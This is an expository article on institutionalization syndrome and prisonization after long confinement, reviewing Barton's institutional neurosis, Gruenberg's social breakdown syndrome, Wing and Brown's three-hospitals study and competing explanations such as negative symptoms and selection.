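# Institutionalization Syndrome and Prisonization after Long Confinement

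## What long confinement is said to do to people

Institutionalization syndrome is a name for the apathy, dependence and lost initiative that psychiatrists and sociologists have attributed to long residence in a mental hospital, prison or other closed institution. Writing about it often describes the long-stay patient who sits idle on the ward, takes no interest in the outside world and would rather stay when staff bring up discharge. It also describes the released prisoner who waits for somebody to tell him what to do next. The usual account is that both could once run their own lives and lost the ability through years of having everything decided for them. This may be right, but the patient was ill before he entered the hospital and the prisoner may have been poor at planning before his arrest, so their present condition doesn't show whether confinement caused it.

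Concern about the effects of long confinement predates the technical terms for them. *The Case of the Neurasthenic* (1919), an article in the journal *The Hospital*, warned that tuberculosis sanatoria often sent patients home physically recovered but slack in character. The patients had lost their taste for work because every detail of the day was arranged for them. Tuberculosis is not a mental illness, so madness could not explain this idleness. The article also said the danger was greatest for people with little initiative to begin with, which gives some support to the view that the sanatorium was not to blame.

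Russell Barton, a British psychiatrist, gave the condition a medical name, "institutional neurosis", in 1959. The third edition of his *Institutional Neurosis* (Barton, 1976) defines it as a disease characterised by apathy, lack of initiative, submissiveness and loss of interest in anything not personal or immediate. *Understanding psychiatric institutionalization* (Chow and Priebe, 2013) recounts other writers' terms. John Wing, who studied long-stay men in two large English hospitals in the 1950s, used "institutionalism" for a condition whose central feature was growing indifference to life outside. Ernest Gruenberg described a "social breakdown syndrome", in which a patient loses his normal roles in stages and finally accepts the role of the chronically sick. These terms describe largely the same condition but emphasise different features.

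The word "institutionalization" itself causes more trouble, because it has at least four meanings. Chow and Priebe found them in 61 papers from eleven Western countries, published between 1961 and 2012:

- the physical institution, with its locked doors, high walls and remote site;
- the laws and policies that restrict a patient's freedom, such as compulsory admission;
- the relationship in which clinicians take responsibility for patients and decide things on their behalf;
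- the patient's own adaptation to institutional care.

A person can be institutionalized in one of these senses and not in another. Someone under a compulsory treatment order can live in his own flat, and a patient may spend a month on a locked ward and come out with his habits intact. The syndrome concerns the patient's adaptation, which is the subject from here on. Adaptation dominated the early papers, but Chow and Priebe found it in only a small share of those published after the 1960s, when care had moved out of the big hospitals. Much of the research on it is therefore old.

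The parts of the syndrome do not always occur together. One of the papers in the review describes "Samuel", who spent 36 years in a large mental hospital in Northern Ireland, the first 25 of them as an involuntary patient. When he was free to go he refused, because he was happy there, but he stayed active. He used the hospital as a lodging house, went regularly to church and did odd jobs such as gardening for other churchgoers. A researcher who counted his refusal as a symptom would have to explain why it was not simply a preference, and perhaps a sensible one for a man of his age with nowhere better to live.

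### Lost initiative and learned culture

*Disease and the social environment*, the opening chapter of a 1970 book by Wing and his colleague George Brown, treats institutionalism as a sociological concept with uses well outside schizophrenia and mental hospitals. In *The Psychological Impact of Incarceration*, the American psychologist Haney (2001) describes how prisoners who at first resent the loss of everyday choices may come to find it natural, and then to rely on the timetable and the staff to organize their day. In rare, extreme cases, he says, they lose the capacity to start things for themselves and become very uncomfortable when they regain their freedom. He adds that the psychological effects of imprisonment vary from person to person and are often reversible. He also describes a second kind of dependence, in which living under outside control for so long weakens a prisoner's self-control.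 After release, such a prisoner may show plenty of initiative, but mostly in ways that harm him.

Haney uses "institutionalization" and "prisonization" for the same process, but it is better to keep them apart, because learning a culture is different from losing initiative. Donald Clemmer introduced "prisonization" in 1940 to describe how prisoners take on the customs, norms and general culture of the prison. Haney's own list of adaptations has separate entries for dependence on the institution's structure and adoption of the exploitative norms of prison culture. A prisoner who lends tobacco at interest, collects his debts and avoids speaking to officers is thoroughly prisonized but still has plenty of initiative. A patient on a back ward may have stopped doing anything at all without adopting any code from the other patients.

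Survival in a dangerous prison can even require initiative. Haney cites Richard McCorkle's survey of a maximum-security prison in Tennessee, where almost three-quarters of the prisoners said they had been forced to "get tough" with another man to avoid victimization, and more than a quarter kept a weapon nearby. Other prisoners seek safety by making themselves inconspicuous. Those who become apathetic as well as withdrawn do begin to resemble institutionalized patients, and Haney observes that their condition looks much like clinical depression.

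### The hospitals and their closure

Most of the evidence on patients comes from a kind of hospital that has largely disappeared. In the early 1950s, Norway's mental hospitals held about 125 patients for every 100 beds, according to *De-institutionalisation and trans-institutionalisation* (Pedersen and Kolstad, 2009). The average stay was close to three years, and some patients remained for decades or for life. Erving Goffman, an American sociologist who did fieldwork in 1955–56 in a Washington institution with more than 7,000 inmates, called such places "total institutions". He used the term for places where people live every part of their lives in the company of many others, on a schedule imposed from above and cut off from the wider society, and he included prisons and monasteries.

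Drugs that suppress psychotic symptoms such as hallucinations and delusions arrived in the early 1950s and made it possible to look after more patients outside hospital. Britain and the United States began to shrink their hospitals in the mid-1950s, and more than half a million long-stay patients eventually left hospital in the two countries. In most of Western Europe, the change gathered speed only in the 1970s. Pedersen and Kolstad list several other causes, including disability pensions, public housing, pressure on state budgets, and criticism of institutions by writers like Goffman. Treatment, surroundings and prospects outside all changed within a few years of one another, which makes it hard to tell what the hospitals themselves did to patients. If a patient became livelier in 1960, any of these changes could be the reason.

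### Negative symptoms

The great difficulty on the hospital side is schizophrenia, the diagnosis of many long-stay patients. Its best-known symptoms are additions to normal experience, such as voices and delusions. Psychiatrists call the losses "negative symptoms", and Galderisi, Mucci and colleagues (2021), in *EPA guidance on assessment of negative symptoms in schizophrenia*, give the five that specialists now recognize:

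- avolition: the person begins and keeps up fewer purposeful activities, for want of motivation;
- anhedonia: less pleasure, either in the moment or in looking forward to something;
- asociality: less contact with others, because the drive to form and keep relationships is weaker;
- blunted affect: less expression of emotion in face, voice and gesture;
- alogia: fewer words, and less spontaneous elaboration.

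The list closely resembles Barton's definition. A man with avolition and asociality sits on the ward, does nothing and talks to nobody, and an observer who did not know his history could take him for a typical case of institutional neurosis.

Large surveys cited by Galderisi and colleagues found at least one negative symptom of moderate severity in 50 to 60% of patients with schizophrenia. Between 50 and 90% of people with disorders of this kind show negative symptoms during their first episode. *What is schizophrenia*, a recent review of the symptoms, reports that they usually begin even earlier, before psychosis does, and long confinement cannot have caused symptoms that were present before the first admission.

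The hospital could still have made the symptoms worse, however. Psychiatrists separate primary negative symptoms, which they think arise from the disease process itself, from secondary ones, which have other causes, such as depression, the side effects of drugs, or withdrawal by a patient who believes that people are plotting against him. *Primary and Secondary Negative Symptoms in Schizophrenia* includes among these causes the social deprivation that follows long stays in hospital and the loss of close relatives. Psychiatrists today therefore accept that the institution may have an effect, but they have no easy way to see it in a given patient, since flatness from the illness, from depression and from an empty life can look the same in an interview.

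A survey from Malaysia shows how a straightforward study cannot resolve the problem. Tan (1979), in *Institutional Neurosis*, randomly sampled 50 men and 50 women from the long-stay wards of Hospital Bahagia, a large mental hospital, and rated them on the features Barton had described. The patients had been there for an average of about 19 years. The results matched Barton's description very closely. Tan found 91% submissive, 93% without individuality, 96% resigned to things going on as they were, and 63% apathetic. When asked about leaving, 45% were content to stay and 39% said the prospect frightened them.

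Yet 73% of the sample had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and Tan conceded that this made it difficult to show that the syndrome was separate from the illness. Thirty-one patients did not know their own names. Barton's definition does not include this, and it suggests that some patients had graver impairments than a dull routine would produce. Severity was unrelated to length of stay, which counts against the idea that every further year in hospital does further damage. Harm could still have occurred early in the stay, because every patient had already been there for at least two years, and most for far longer. Severity was related to schooling, at least among the men. Of the 79 patients who had never been to school, 51 were severe cases, against 8 of the 21 who had. Few patients would have first gone to school in hospital, so this difference, whatever its cause, dates from before admission.

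### Three explanations and what each predicts

The institution may have caused the apathy, or the person may have arrived with it because of illness or character. The remaining possibility is selection, meaning that groups differ because of who enters, stays or leaves, not because of anything the institution does to them.

Selection is the least obvious of these. Suppose a hospital admits 100 people, 30 of whom are apathetic on arrival. Each year it discharges 20% of the active patients, who ask to leave and have somewhere to live, but only 5% of the apathetic ones. Nobody's condition changes. After five years about half of those who remain are apathetic, and after ten years about 70% are. A visitor who compared the new arrivals with the ten-year residents would conclude that the hospital had made the residents apathetic.

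The explanations part company over what should happen as a stay lengthens, when surroundings improve, and after release.

| Explanation | Longer stay | Better surroundings | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the institution | The same person grows more apathetic and less willing to leave, even allowing for age and illness | Apathy lifts without any new treatment for the illness | Difficult at first, then some recovery of initiative |
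| Illness or prior character | Apathy follows the course of the illness or the earlier character, inside hospital or out | Little change | Little change |
| Selection | Long-stay groups look worse, though individuals have not got worse | Little change in any individual | The first to leave do well and the last do badly |

Real cases will be less clear-cut than the table. A habit of dependence may become so fixed that it continues after release, in which case a failure to recover would not rule out the institution as the cause. An illness may also respond to a person's surroundings. And the causes can act together. Wing held that the damage depended on the social pressures of the institution, how long the person was exposed to them, and the person's existing predisposition.

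Surroundings and symptoms can also be linked outside institutions, where it is again unclear which came first. Strauss, Luther and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental deprivation is associated with reward processing impairments and negative symptoms*, rated 114 outpatients with schizophrenia and scored their home neighbourhoods for poverty, housing, education and employment. Patients in more deprived areas had worse negative symptoms, especially avolition and alogia. A barren environment may reduce motivation, but people with little motivation may also earn less and end up living where rent is low.

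Wing (1962) took random samples of men with schizophrenia from two London mental hospitals. All were under sixty and had been resident for at least two years. He rated their symptoms, their behaviour on the ward and their attitude to discharge. The men who had been in longest were more often unwilling to leave, even after he allowed for age and type of symptoms. Their symptoms were no worse than those of men with shorter stays, and their behaviour on the ward differed on only one item. Wing concluded that patients gradually become indifferent to events outside the hospital. *The nature of institutionalism in mental hospitals* (Wing, 1970) reports the same link between length of stay and attitude in a later and larger body of material, and treats this gradual acquiescence as the central feature of institutionalism.

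These results suggest that a patient's idleness and his reluctance to leave are separate problems. Men who had stayed longer were more reluctant to leave, but they did not seem to be more idle, at least after the second year. Wing could not rule out a rapid decline before then. The results also count against the simplest version of selection, in which the hospital keeps releasing its healthiest patients, because Wing did not find sicker men in the longest-stay groups. Selection by attitude is harder to exclude, since he saw each man at only one point in time and those who badly wanted to leave may already have gone. A study would have to interview the same men again years later, and keep track of those who had left, to tell whether the men had changed their minds or the ones who wanted to leave had gone.

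## How hospital routine is said to produce apathy and dependence

Barton began using the term "institutional neurosis" in 1956, in handouts for nurses at Shenley Hospital, near London, where he was developing rehabilitation programmes. He believed that the hospital's way of caring for patients caused a disorder separate from the illness that had brought them in, and that patients could recover from it if the staff changed their methods. He and later writers gave different accounts of how routine produces apathy, and observers have seen only parts of the process.

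### Barton's clinical picture

Apathy and submissiveness are the core of the condition, but Barton added other signs. The patient takes no interest in the future and seems unable to make practical plans. Her washing, dress and toilet habits get worse. Sometimes she shows no resentment at harsh or unfair orders.

The worst cases are mute and sit in the same chair day after day. A less severe case is the patient who works on the ward and has given up the rest of her life to the institution without protest. The mildest cases are cheerful and active, enjoy the hospital's facilities and often do some handicraft, but they object whenever anyone tries to help them leave. By this standard, Samuel, the churchgoing gardener who refused his discharge, would probably count as a mild case, though he did not lack initiative.

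Otherwise docile patients sometimes became aggressive. Staff tended to blame these outbursts on mental illness, but when Barton looked into them he often found that another patient, an employee or a visitor had been unkind. He admitted that similar provocation at other times produced no response.

Barton also described a characteristic posture. The patient holds her hands across her body or tucks them behind her apron, with her shoulders drooping and her head forward. She shuffles, hardly moving her hips and knees, although the joints move fully when a doctor examines them. The phenothiazines, the first drugs for psychosis, produce a similar stoop, but Barton said the posture was common in hospitals and workhouses long before those drugs arrived in 1953. He suggested that too much sitting might cause it. Tan found no severe cases among his 100 Malaysian patients and thought the hospital's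 daily evening walks might be the reason, which fits Barton's suggestion.

Case notes were another source of evidence. "Dull, depressed and solitary" pointed to a severe case, and "has settled down well" or "gives no trouble" to a mild one, so even a nurse's praise could be a sign of the syndrome. Barton often found such remarks in the notes of people who had been in hospital for many years but could leave and live independently after a year of treatment. But a nurse might write the same words about a contented patient, or about one with negative symptoms.

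### Telling it from other conditions

Depression was fairly easy to distinguish from institutional neurosis. A depressed patient may be just as inactive, but Barton held that institutional neurosis lacks the gloom, guilt and agitation of depression. An underactive thyroid also makes people slow and inclined to stay in bed, but it changes the face and voice and shows up in blood tests. Dementia was harder to distinguish, because a patient with brain damage could also have institutional neurosis.

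Schizophrenia was the hardest condition to distinguish from institutional neurosis. Barton conceded that its later stages may look exactly the same, and that delusions or hallucinations often persist alongside the neurosis. He proposed that staff make the diagnosis after an intensive course of rehabilitation, based on how much of the patient's apathy had gone away.

This test assumes that the same treatment would not have improved the apathy of schizophrenia. Wing and Brown thought it could. According to Tan, they held that an understimulating environment can worsen withdrawal that is part of the illness itself. If so, a patient's improvement shows that his surroundings mattered, but not that he had a second disease. Continued apathy doesn't settle the matter either, because the programme may have been too weak or come too late.

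Barton expected the objection that recovery under treatment was not enough to establish a new disease. He replied that people without mental disorders sometimes develop similar symptoms in prisoner-of-war camps, orphanages, sanatoria and convents. He also agreed with Denis Martin, who wrote about the condition in 1955, that every type of mental illness could hardly lead to the same end state on its own.

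Several earlier descriptions partly support Barton. He cites Abraham Myerson, who wrote in 1939 that ordinary hospital care put schizophrenic patients in a "motivational vacuum" and produced a "prison stupor". Myerson thought this stupor interacted with the patient's own retreat from other people. In 1947 Richard Asher described a "dismal lethargy" in some patients who had spent too long in bed with physical illnesses. A year later Bruno Bettelheim and Emmy Sylvester reported rigid, passive behaviour in emotionally disturbed children in an institution.

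Liberakis (1977), in *Some Factors Predisposing to Institutionalism in Chronic Psychiatric Patients*, finds a parallel in John Cassian, who described "acedia" among young monks more than fifteen centuries before Barton. The monks felt tired, lost the courage to work and wandered in and out of their cells for no reason. Cassian prescribed manual labour. The monks were also horrified by their surroundings, whereas Barton's patients were resigned to theirs and might resist leaving.

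These descriptions all come from people who already blamed the institution, and none compares patients with similar people living elsewhere. Barton himself did not think an institution was necessary to cause the symptoms. He suspected that hermits, some housewives and pensioners living alone had similar ones, which would make isolation and idleness more important than locked doors.

### What the routine takes away

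The second edition of Barton's book (1966) lists seven factors associated with the condition, and the third (1976) adds an eighth, "brutality, browbeating and teasing". Scandals in British hospitals probably contributed to the addition, since Tan cites official reports on Farleigh, Whittingham and South Ockendon hospitals, published between 1971 and 1974, as proof that such brutality occurred. The third edition also refers to the bossiness of "staff" where the second specified medical and nursing staff, but the other headings did not change.

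Tan looked for all eight factors at Hospital Bahagia and compared patients he rated as severe cases of institutional neurosis with less severe ones. He saw each patient only once, so his figures can show that a factor and the condition occurred together, but not which came first.

**Lost contact with the outside.** A patient without visitors has nobody to bring news or ask about his plans, and he may stop thinking about life beyond the ward. Tan found that 21 of the 100 patients had a visit in their first six months in hospital, but only four had one in the six months before the survey. Relatives could have stopped coming because patients no longer responded to them, and after nineteen years some relatives had presumably died.

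**Enforced idleness.** Without work, patients have little reason to get up, and in time they stop looking for things to do. Barton's remedy was a sequence of useful occupation, recreation and social events for 14 hours a day, seven days a week. At Hospital Bahagia, the severe cases took part in fewer activities, and the difference was statistically significant in both sexes. Apathetic people do less wherever they live, but Tan notes that the occupational therapy unit had room for about 20 patients from wards holding more than 1,000, so most could not have gone even if they had wanted to.

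**Staff conduct.** Bossy staff decide everything, so patients get no practice in making decisions and learn to wait for orders. Brutality makes protest dangerous, so patients are likely to submit. Thirty of Tan's patients had a history of abuse, and another 26 could not or would not say. Those with such a history were no more likely to be severe cases. When Tan asked patients whether there were too many regulations, about half said no and the rest did not answer. He suggested that the denials might reflect submissiveness, but that poor education or low intelligence could also explain them. The question cannot test the effect of bossy staff if complaints are taken as evidence of bossiness and the lack of complaints as evidence of the submissiveness it produces.

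**Lost friends, possessions and personal events.** Photographs, birthdays and a person's own clothes help to keep a life separate from the ward, and Barton grouped their loss with the loss of friends. According to Tan, all 100 patients had lost their friends, only six could remember their birthdays, and only 14 owned any of the things he asked about, which included clothes, a comb and photographs. Among the women, 11 of the 23 less severe cases owned something, compared with one of the 27 severe cases. But a woman who is less ill is also better able to ask for a comb and keep it.

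Drugs that calm disturbed patients can also make them slow and uninterested. But 63 of Tan's patients were apathetic and only 33 were taking antipsychotic drugs, so at least 30 apathetic patients were not taking them. Earlier doses or other sedatives could still have had some effect.

**Ward atmosphere.** Patients on a neglected ward may come to feel that nothing matters. The wards at Hospital Bahagia had bleak walls, cramped beds, a smell of urine and toilets without doors. Even so, 56 patients told Tan that they were happy with the atmosphere, and only 12 said they were unhappy. To show whether the atmosphere made anyone apathetic, a study would have to compare good wards with bad ones. Wing and Brown had already attempted roughly this with three English hospitals.

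A patient with no home, job or family waiting for him has little to plan for and stops planning. His fear of discharge may then reflect an accurate judgement of his chances rather than a loss of initiative.

These factors overlap a good deal. When a family stops visiting, the patient loses his main contact with the outside, his presents and probably his best chance of a home, so it is hard to tell from a survey which loss did the harm.

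### One patient's day

A hypothetical woman on one of the wards that Tan surveyed can show how many decisions such a life removes. She wakes when the staff wake everybody. She wears the clothes they give her because she owns none. She may leave her bed for someone else to make, as 71 of the 100 patients did. She probably washes herself, as 73 did, but at a time that suits the ward.

Somebody else decides what the patient eats and when. In the survey, only one patient prepared any food, 20 helped to serve it and seven washed their own dishes. After breakfast, 34 helped to clean the ward. Nine went to occupational therapy, but she does not have a place there, so she sits in her chair until lunch, and again until the evening walk. Most of the other patients go on the walk too, and the staff choose its time and route. She has no visitors that day, and she goes to bed at the same time as the rest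 of the patients on the ward.

By then she has made no decisions about meals, clothes, money, company or work, and hardly anything she has done has affected what happened next. Tan counted activities, though, not decisions, and some of his patients may have been too ill to make a bed whoever was in charge. Soldiers in barracks also get up, eat and go to bed when told to, and most of them don't become apathetic, but they have work, friends and a date when they can leave. If Barton was right about his other factors, the timetable is harmful because patients lack these things.

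### Pressure, exposure and predisposition

Barton's list does not explain why some patients become apathetic and dependent while others on the same ward do not. Wing's account, as Chow and Priebe report it, can accommodate such differences because it includes predisposition as well as pressure and length of exposure. Someone who had few interests and few friends before admission might decline quickly even on a fairly good ward, while another person might resist for years on a bad one.

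Such an account is weak because it can fit almost any result after the fact. If a man is still lively after twenty years, one can say that he was not predisposed. To avoid this, a researcher has to find out who is predisposed without looking at who became apathetic.

Liberakis surveyed all 274 psychiatric patients in hospital-supervised boarding homes in Newfoundland and a random sample of 50 long-stay patients on the hospital's wards. He searched the records for handicaps already present at first admission. Institutionalism was associated with low intelligence, poor schooling, and disabilities of hearing, speech, movement or hand use. It was not associated with poor sight, being unmarried, having had a low-status job, or being unusually young or old at admission.

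In his view, the first group all limit communication and activity. This mechanism is plausible, because a deaf patient misses most of the talk on the ward and gets less out of a visit, so the same surroundings give him less stimulation than they give his neighbour. But Liberakis measured institutionalism on a scale of social withdrawal, and a man who has trouble speaking could score as withdrawn because he talks less, without having lost interest in anything.

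He found institutionalism in 80% of the ward patients and about 30% of those in boarding homes. Greater pressure on the wards could explain the difference, but the hospital may also have found it easier to place its livelier patients outside. Some people had the condition even though they received visitors and went home. They tended to be deluded, threatening in manner or hard of hearing, and their illness or handicap may have had the effect that Barton expected from lost contact.

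### Gruenberg's seven steps

In Gruenberg's account the trouble starts well before the patient reaches the ward. A committee of the American Public Health Association named the social breakdown syndrome in 1962, and Gruenberg (1974), in *The Social Breakdown Syndrome and Its Prevention*, sets out seven steps towards its chronic form:

1. A gap opens between what a person can do and what others expect of him. Usually it closes again, because he improves, gets away or finds an acceptable excuse.
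2. If it stays open, he and the people around him agree that he is to blame. He becomes unsure of himself and relies more on others to tell him what is right. His attempts to put matters right make them worse, until he explodes or withdraws.
3. Others label him crazy, and someone recommends the hospital.
4. His community sends him there. Legal commitment does the most damage, because his closest relatives join in asking for it.
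5. The hospital expects him to do only what he is told. Nobody blames him for his failures any more, but what he thinks or says has almost no bearing on daily life.
6. He obeys in order to stay out of trouble, though he still sees himself as different from the other patients, and he loses touch with his family.
7. He comes to identify with the other patients and fits in as a "good patient", or sometimes as one of the rebels for whom the hospital also has a place. His ability to work and hold an ordinary conversation declines from disuse.

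Gruenberg illustrates the early steps with the case of a laboratory scientist who lost his job in a mass layoff. After six months without work, he joined a training course for salesmen, which he thought beneath him. On the first day he called the instructor a liar and a thief. The firm sent him home, where he threatened to throw his eldest child out of a window. At the mental hospital, the staff put him on an open ward and told his family that his illness was treatable and that they could visit at any time. His belligerence stopped almost at once, and he was home within a few weeks.

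In Gruenberg's view, calling the man sick closed the gap by excusing him from what he could not do, and the early promise of discharge kept him from settling into the sick role. But the staff also gave him tranquillizers, and Gruenberg says that such episodes often end in days or weeks without treatment, so the man might have recovered without the label or the promise.

The syndrome is broader than Barton's because it includes shouting, violence and self-harm as well as withdrawal. About two-thirds of episodes begin outside hospital, so hospitals cannot have started most of them, though they may have prolonged them. A 1963 survey for a new psychiatric service in Dutchess County, New York, found 139 current cases among people aged 16 to 64. Of these, 40 were living in the community and 72 had a diagnosis of schizophrenia. This is some evidence that the behaviour is not limited to one illness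 or one kind of building.

The research behind the survey measured patients' behaviour, not the seven steps. In the exploratory phase, described in *Identifying Cases of the Social Breakdown Syndrome*, Gruenberg, Brandon and Kasius asked ward staff what randomly chosen patients had been doing over the previous few days. According to Gruenberg, the final questionnaire covered such things as whether patients spoke, needed help getting dressed, had money, had a work assignment and were away from the ward. Several of these depend on what the staff allow, so a patient without a job or money on a locked ward could look more broken down than he would on an open one.

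The researchers also left out subjective experience, though doubting oneself and beginning to identify with other patients are mostly subjective. Gruenberg openly presented the sequence as a hypothesis, writing only that it "can be postulated".

### How a routine could become a habit

His last step includes the simplest proposed mechanism, that people lose skills they do not use. *The Case of the Neurasthenic* had already made this argument in 1919 about soldiers with nervous exhaustion. It predicted that a man who had not used his will for many months would need time and exercise to get it back, and it recommended giving such patients definite work during treatment.

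Disuse plausibly explains the loss of particular skills. A woman who has not cooked or handled money for twenty years will probably be bad at both. It is less clear that disuse weakens initiative in general, and some examples in the 1919 article fit that explanation poorly. One patient was too exhausted to be a clerk but quite ready to go on tour with a theatrical company. If disuse had weakened his initiative, he should have lacked the initiative to tour as well. It seems more likely that he did not want to be a clerk.

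Staff may also reward dependence without meaning to. People tend to repeat behavior that brings them attention or relief and to stop behavior that brings them nothing. A busy nurse can dress a slow patient faster than he can dress himself, and if she talks to him while she does it, he gets attention for not dressing himself.

Staff responses to dependence have been observed directly, though in nursing homes rather than mental hospitals. From the late 1970s the psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues had observers record what elderly residents did while washing, dressing and eating, and what the people around them did next. Staff usually responded when residents acted dependently, usually in ways that supported the dependence, and mostly did not respond when residents managed by themselves. Baltes called these patterns the dependency-support script and the independence-ignore script,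 and found them in both American and German homes.

The staff's side of the exchange is therefore well documented. The records do not by themselves show that the attention made residents more dependent, because some residents needed the help, and a nurse who ignored a frail man struggling with his shoes would be neglecting him. Applying the finding to a forty-year-old patient with schizophrenia on a back ward also requires a further inference, because there might be too few nurses there to give anyone much attention.

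Learned helplessness is a different idea, although it can lead to the same behaviour. In a 1967 experiment, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to dogs in harnesses. Some dogs could stop the shocks by pressing a panel, while others received the same shocks and could not stop them. Later they put each dog in a box where it could escape further shocks by jumping over a barrier. Most of the dogs that had been able to stop the first shocks learned to jump, as did dogs that had received none. Most of the dogs that had had no control did not, and many lay down and took the shocks. Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference.

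A patient whose complaints and requests never change anything might learn the same lesson. Baltes, however, thought that dependence in nursing homes was often the opposite of helplessness, because residents who asked for help got company and some control over the staff. A helpless patient would give up trying altogether, but a patient who has learned that dependence works would still make an effort whenever it brought him something he wanted, including an effort to stay in hospital.

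Maier and Seligman later reversed their account of what is learned. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), drawing largely on studies of rats' brains, they argued that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged bad events, and that an animal suppresses it by learning that it has control. Applied to a hospital, this would mean that the routine could make patients passive just by depriving them of the experience of control, without teaching them to give up. Even a kindly ward might do this by arranging everything for them.

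The passivity in these experiments followed shocks that caused severe and repeated distress, and a ward routine is very different. A patient who is bullied by staff or terrified by his delusions may be in a comparable state. The comparison is much weaker for a patient who is warm, fed and bored. Disuse or a lack of anything worth doing may better explain his idleness.

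## The three hospitals study and its repeat in 1990

Tan's patients all lived in one hospital, so his survey could not show how they would have fared in a better or worse one. Wing and Brown (1961), in *Social Treatment of Chronic Schizophrenia*, compared women with the same diagnosis in three English hospitals where daily life differed greatly. If hospital routine causes apathy, the women in the barest surroundings should be the most withdrawn. Wing and Brown considered the comparison a preliminary experiment, but they had not assigned the women to the hospitals. Any difference between the groups might therefore have been there from the start.

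### The hospitals and the measurements

The 1961 paper calls the hospitals A, B and C. Hospital B was Mapperley in Nottingham, and the others were Netherne in Surrey and Severalls in Essex. According to *The three mental hospitals* (1970), a chapter in Wing and Brown's book about the research, Mapperley dated from 1880 and had 940 beds at the end of 1959, after losing 300 patients in eight years. Barton was one of the three superintendents, each of whom wrote an account of his own policies for the book.

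The psychiatrist G. M. Carstairs, reviewing *Institutionalism and Schizophrenia* (1970), the book that reported the study, described all three hospitals as highly regarded. The survey therefore probably missed the worst conditions in English hospitals at the time, and including them might have revealed larger differences.

In 1960 the researchers surveyed 273 women with schizophrenia who had been in hospital for at least two years. They interviewed the women and grouped them by symptoms, with a separate category for those who were mute. They scored each woman's social withdrawal from nurses' descriptions of her behavior on the ward. The researchers used the term "clinical poverty" for the combination of blunted emotion, little speech and withdrawal, which are among the negative symptoms of schizophrenia.

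They also measured "social poverty", meaning how little each woman's surroundings offered her. They scored the restrictions on her ward as a percentage of the maximum possible and drew up a time budget of her waking hours, including time spent doing nothing. They counted her personal possessions and recorded how often she had contact with staff. Carstairs thought this detail was the study's main advance, because earlier reports of patients improving in better surroundings had seldom specified what had changed in their daily lives.

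| Measure in 1960 | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward restrictiveness, as a share of the maximum | 27% | 40% | 66% |
| Time doing nothing on the ward each day | 2 h 40 min | 2 h 40 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Mute patients | 6% | 14% | 24% |
| Mean withdrawal score (higher is worse) | 2.9 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

The figures fit the prediction well. Hospital C had the strictest wards, twice as much idleness as the others, four times as many mute patients as Hospital A, and the highest withdrawal score. Hospital A was the least restrictive and had the least withdrawn patients.

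Patients in Hospitals A and B spent the same amount of time doing nothing, but Hospital B (Mapperley) had more than twice the proportion of mute women and a clearly higher withdrawal score. Idleness can't explain that difference. Mapperley's stricter wards might, and so might its patients' age and length of stay, since it had more women in their fifties and more who had been there for over 21 years.

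There were also only three hospitals, and restrictiveness and muteness would rank three hospitals in the same order one time in six even if the two were unrelated. The data on individual patients therefore matter a good deal. Wing and Brown found a strong association between social and clinical poverty. They calculated the correlations among fifteen of their main measures in 1960 and again in 1964, and Wing reported that the two sets were closely similar. Different nurses had done the ratings and different people had counted the possessions, so the pattern did not depend on one person's judgement. But any lasting difference between the patients would also produce the same correlations twice.

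Some of the measures also overlap. A woman who sits in silence all day will have a high withdrawal score and a lot of time doing nothing, but these partly record the same behavior. Restrictiveness is less prone to this overlap because it describes the ward, not the patient. Within a hospital, however, staff tend to put the most disturbed or helpless patients on the strictest wards, which would link restriction with illness even if the restrictions did no harm. Comparing whole hospitals largely avoids this problem because each hospital has to place all of its patients somewhere.

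### Were the patients different to begin with?

Comparing the hospitals is fair only if they started with similar patients. Hospital C might have admitted women who were more seriously ill, or it might have been better at discharging the livelier ones. Either would leave it with more mute patients, even if conditions on its wards had harmed nobody.

Wing and Brown looked for such differences. Wing (1970), in *Differences between the hospitals in 1960*, reports that the three groups did not differ significantly in age or length of stay, though he allowed for Mapperley's older and longer-staying patients in the later analysis. He also sensibly compared the occupations of the patients' fathers. A father's job is more likely to show the kind of home a patient came from, because schizophrenia often makes people lose their jobs and her own last job may reflect her illness.

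These checks make some kinds of selection less likely, but they cannot show that the women were equally ill when they arrived, because two women of the same age and background may have very different illnesses.

A rough calculation shows how strong the selection would have to be. Suppose Hospitals A and C had both started with 100 similar patients, of whom 6 were mute, and nobody's condition changed. About 75 of the 94 women who could speak would have to leave Hospital C, and all the mute ones stay, for its share of mute patients to reach 24%. That many might well leave over twenty years. But Hospital A would have to discharge its speaking patients no faster than its mute ones, or its share would rise too. Hospital C, which had the strictest wards, would then have been much better than Hospital A at discharging its livelier patients, which is possible but seems unlikely.

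It is more plausible that Hospital C admitted sicker women. The hospitals served different parts of the country, and some families and doctors may have kept a patient at home until she was very ill. The 1960 figures cannot rule this out. Wing and Brown's follow-up surveys provide better evidence against it, because a woman who was sicker than average on admission should not improve just because her ward does.

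### Wanting to leave

The researchers also asked the women whether they wanted to leave. Pooling the three hospitals gives a clear result:

| Time in hospital | Patients | Some wish to leave | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 years | 93 | 32 | 34% |
| 11 to 20 years | 102 | 19 | 19% |
| 21 years or more | 78 | 4 | 5% |

Only about a third of the women with the shortest stays had any wish to leave, and hardly any of those who had stayed more than two decades did. According to Wing, the link between length of stay and attitude to leaving remained after allowing for age and clinical condition.

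Wing interpreted these figures as showing that women gradually stopped caring about life outside. They could also mean that those who wanted to leave had already left. If every year the women who wanted to go were about 11% less likely than the others to remain, the share who wanted to leave would drop from 34% to about 5% over twenty years, without anyone changing her mind. That is a large difference to sustain for two decades, but it does not seem impossible, since a patient who asks to leave gives her doctors a reason to consider discharging her.

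The groups also entered hospital in different periods. A woman who had been in hospital for 21 years in 1960 had arrived by 1939, when she might have expected to stay for life, whereas one who had been there for five years had arrived as the hospitals were beginning to empty. By 1960 the first woman's parents were probably dead and her friends had lost touch, so her reluctance, like Samuel's, may have been sensible.

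Even interviewing the same women again four years later would have been a weak test of the first explanation. Between the first two groups, the share wanting to leave fell by about 16 percentage points over roughly ten years. At that rate, the expected fall in four years would be only six points. The second interviews would also have missed the women who had wanted to leave and done so.

Among the London men in Wing's 1962 study, too, attitudes to discharge varied with length of stay, but symptoms did not. The finding on symptoms seems at first to conflict with the women's results. If bare surroundings make patients withdrawn, one would expect a man who had lived in them for twenty years to be more withdrawn than one who had lived in them for three.

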